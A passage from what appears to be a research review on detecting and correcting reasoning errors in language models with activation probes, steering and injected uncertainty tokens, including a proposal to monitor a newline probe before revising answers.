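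That last result points to a problem with correction, because no detector could identify errors better than an answer key. The model may repeat the faulty reasoning. The paper also concludes that the signal indicates errors but does not cause them, because steering brought only modest gains and patching in activations from correct traces harmed performance. The patching result is weaker evidence for this conclusion. Accuracy fell to zero in a 3-billion-parameter model, apparently because the inserted activations didn't fit the surrounding computation, and such severe disruption reveals little about what the original signal does.

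Other work has had more success where the error is local. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan improved accuracy by prompting a model again at the arithmetic steps their probes flagged, and Orgad and colleagues improved it by using a probe to choose among sampled answers. Written doubt may also help a model change course when the model didn't write it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) compared the confidence models stated after each step with the effect of inserting expressions of uncertainty. It tested four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters on mathematics problems. According to its full title, the models responded to the inserted doubt but failed to monitor their own reasoning.

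Kumaran and colleagues propose monitoring the newline so that a model revises only when it has the knowledge to improve. For Gemma's trivia answers, this could save computation but would add little accuracy. Only about 40 revisions turned a right answer into a wrong one, so blocking only those would have raised accuracy by about half a percentage point. Correcting the roughly 900 wrong answers that Gemma endorsed and kept could raise it more, but the newline probe for verdicts would miss most of these because it predicts Gemma's own judgement.
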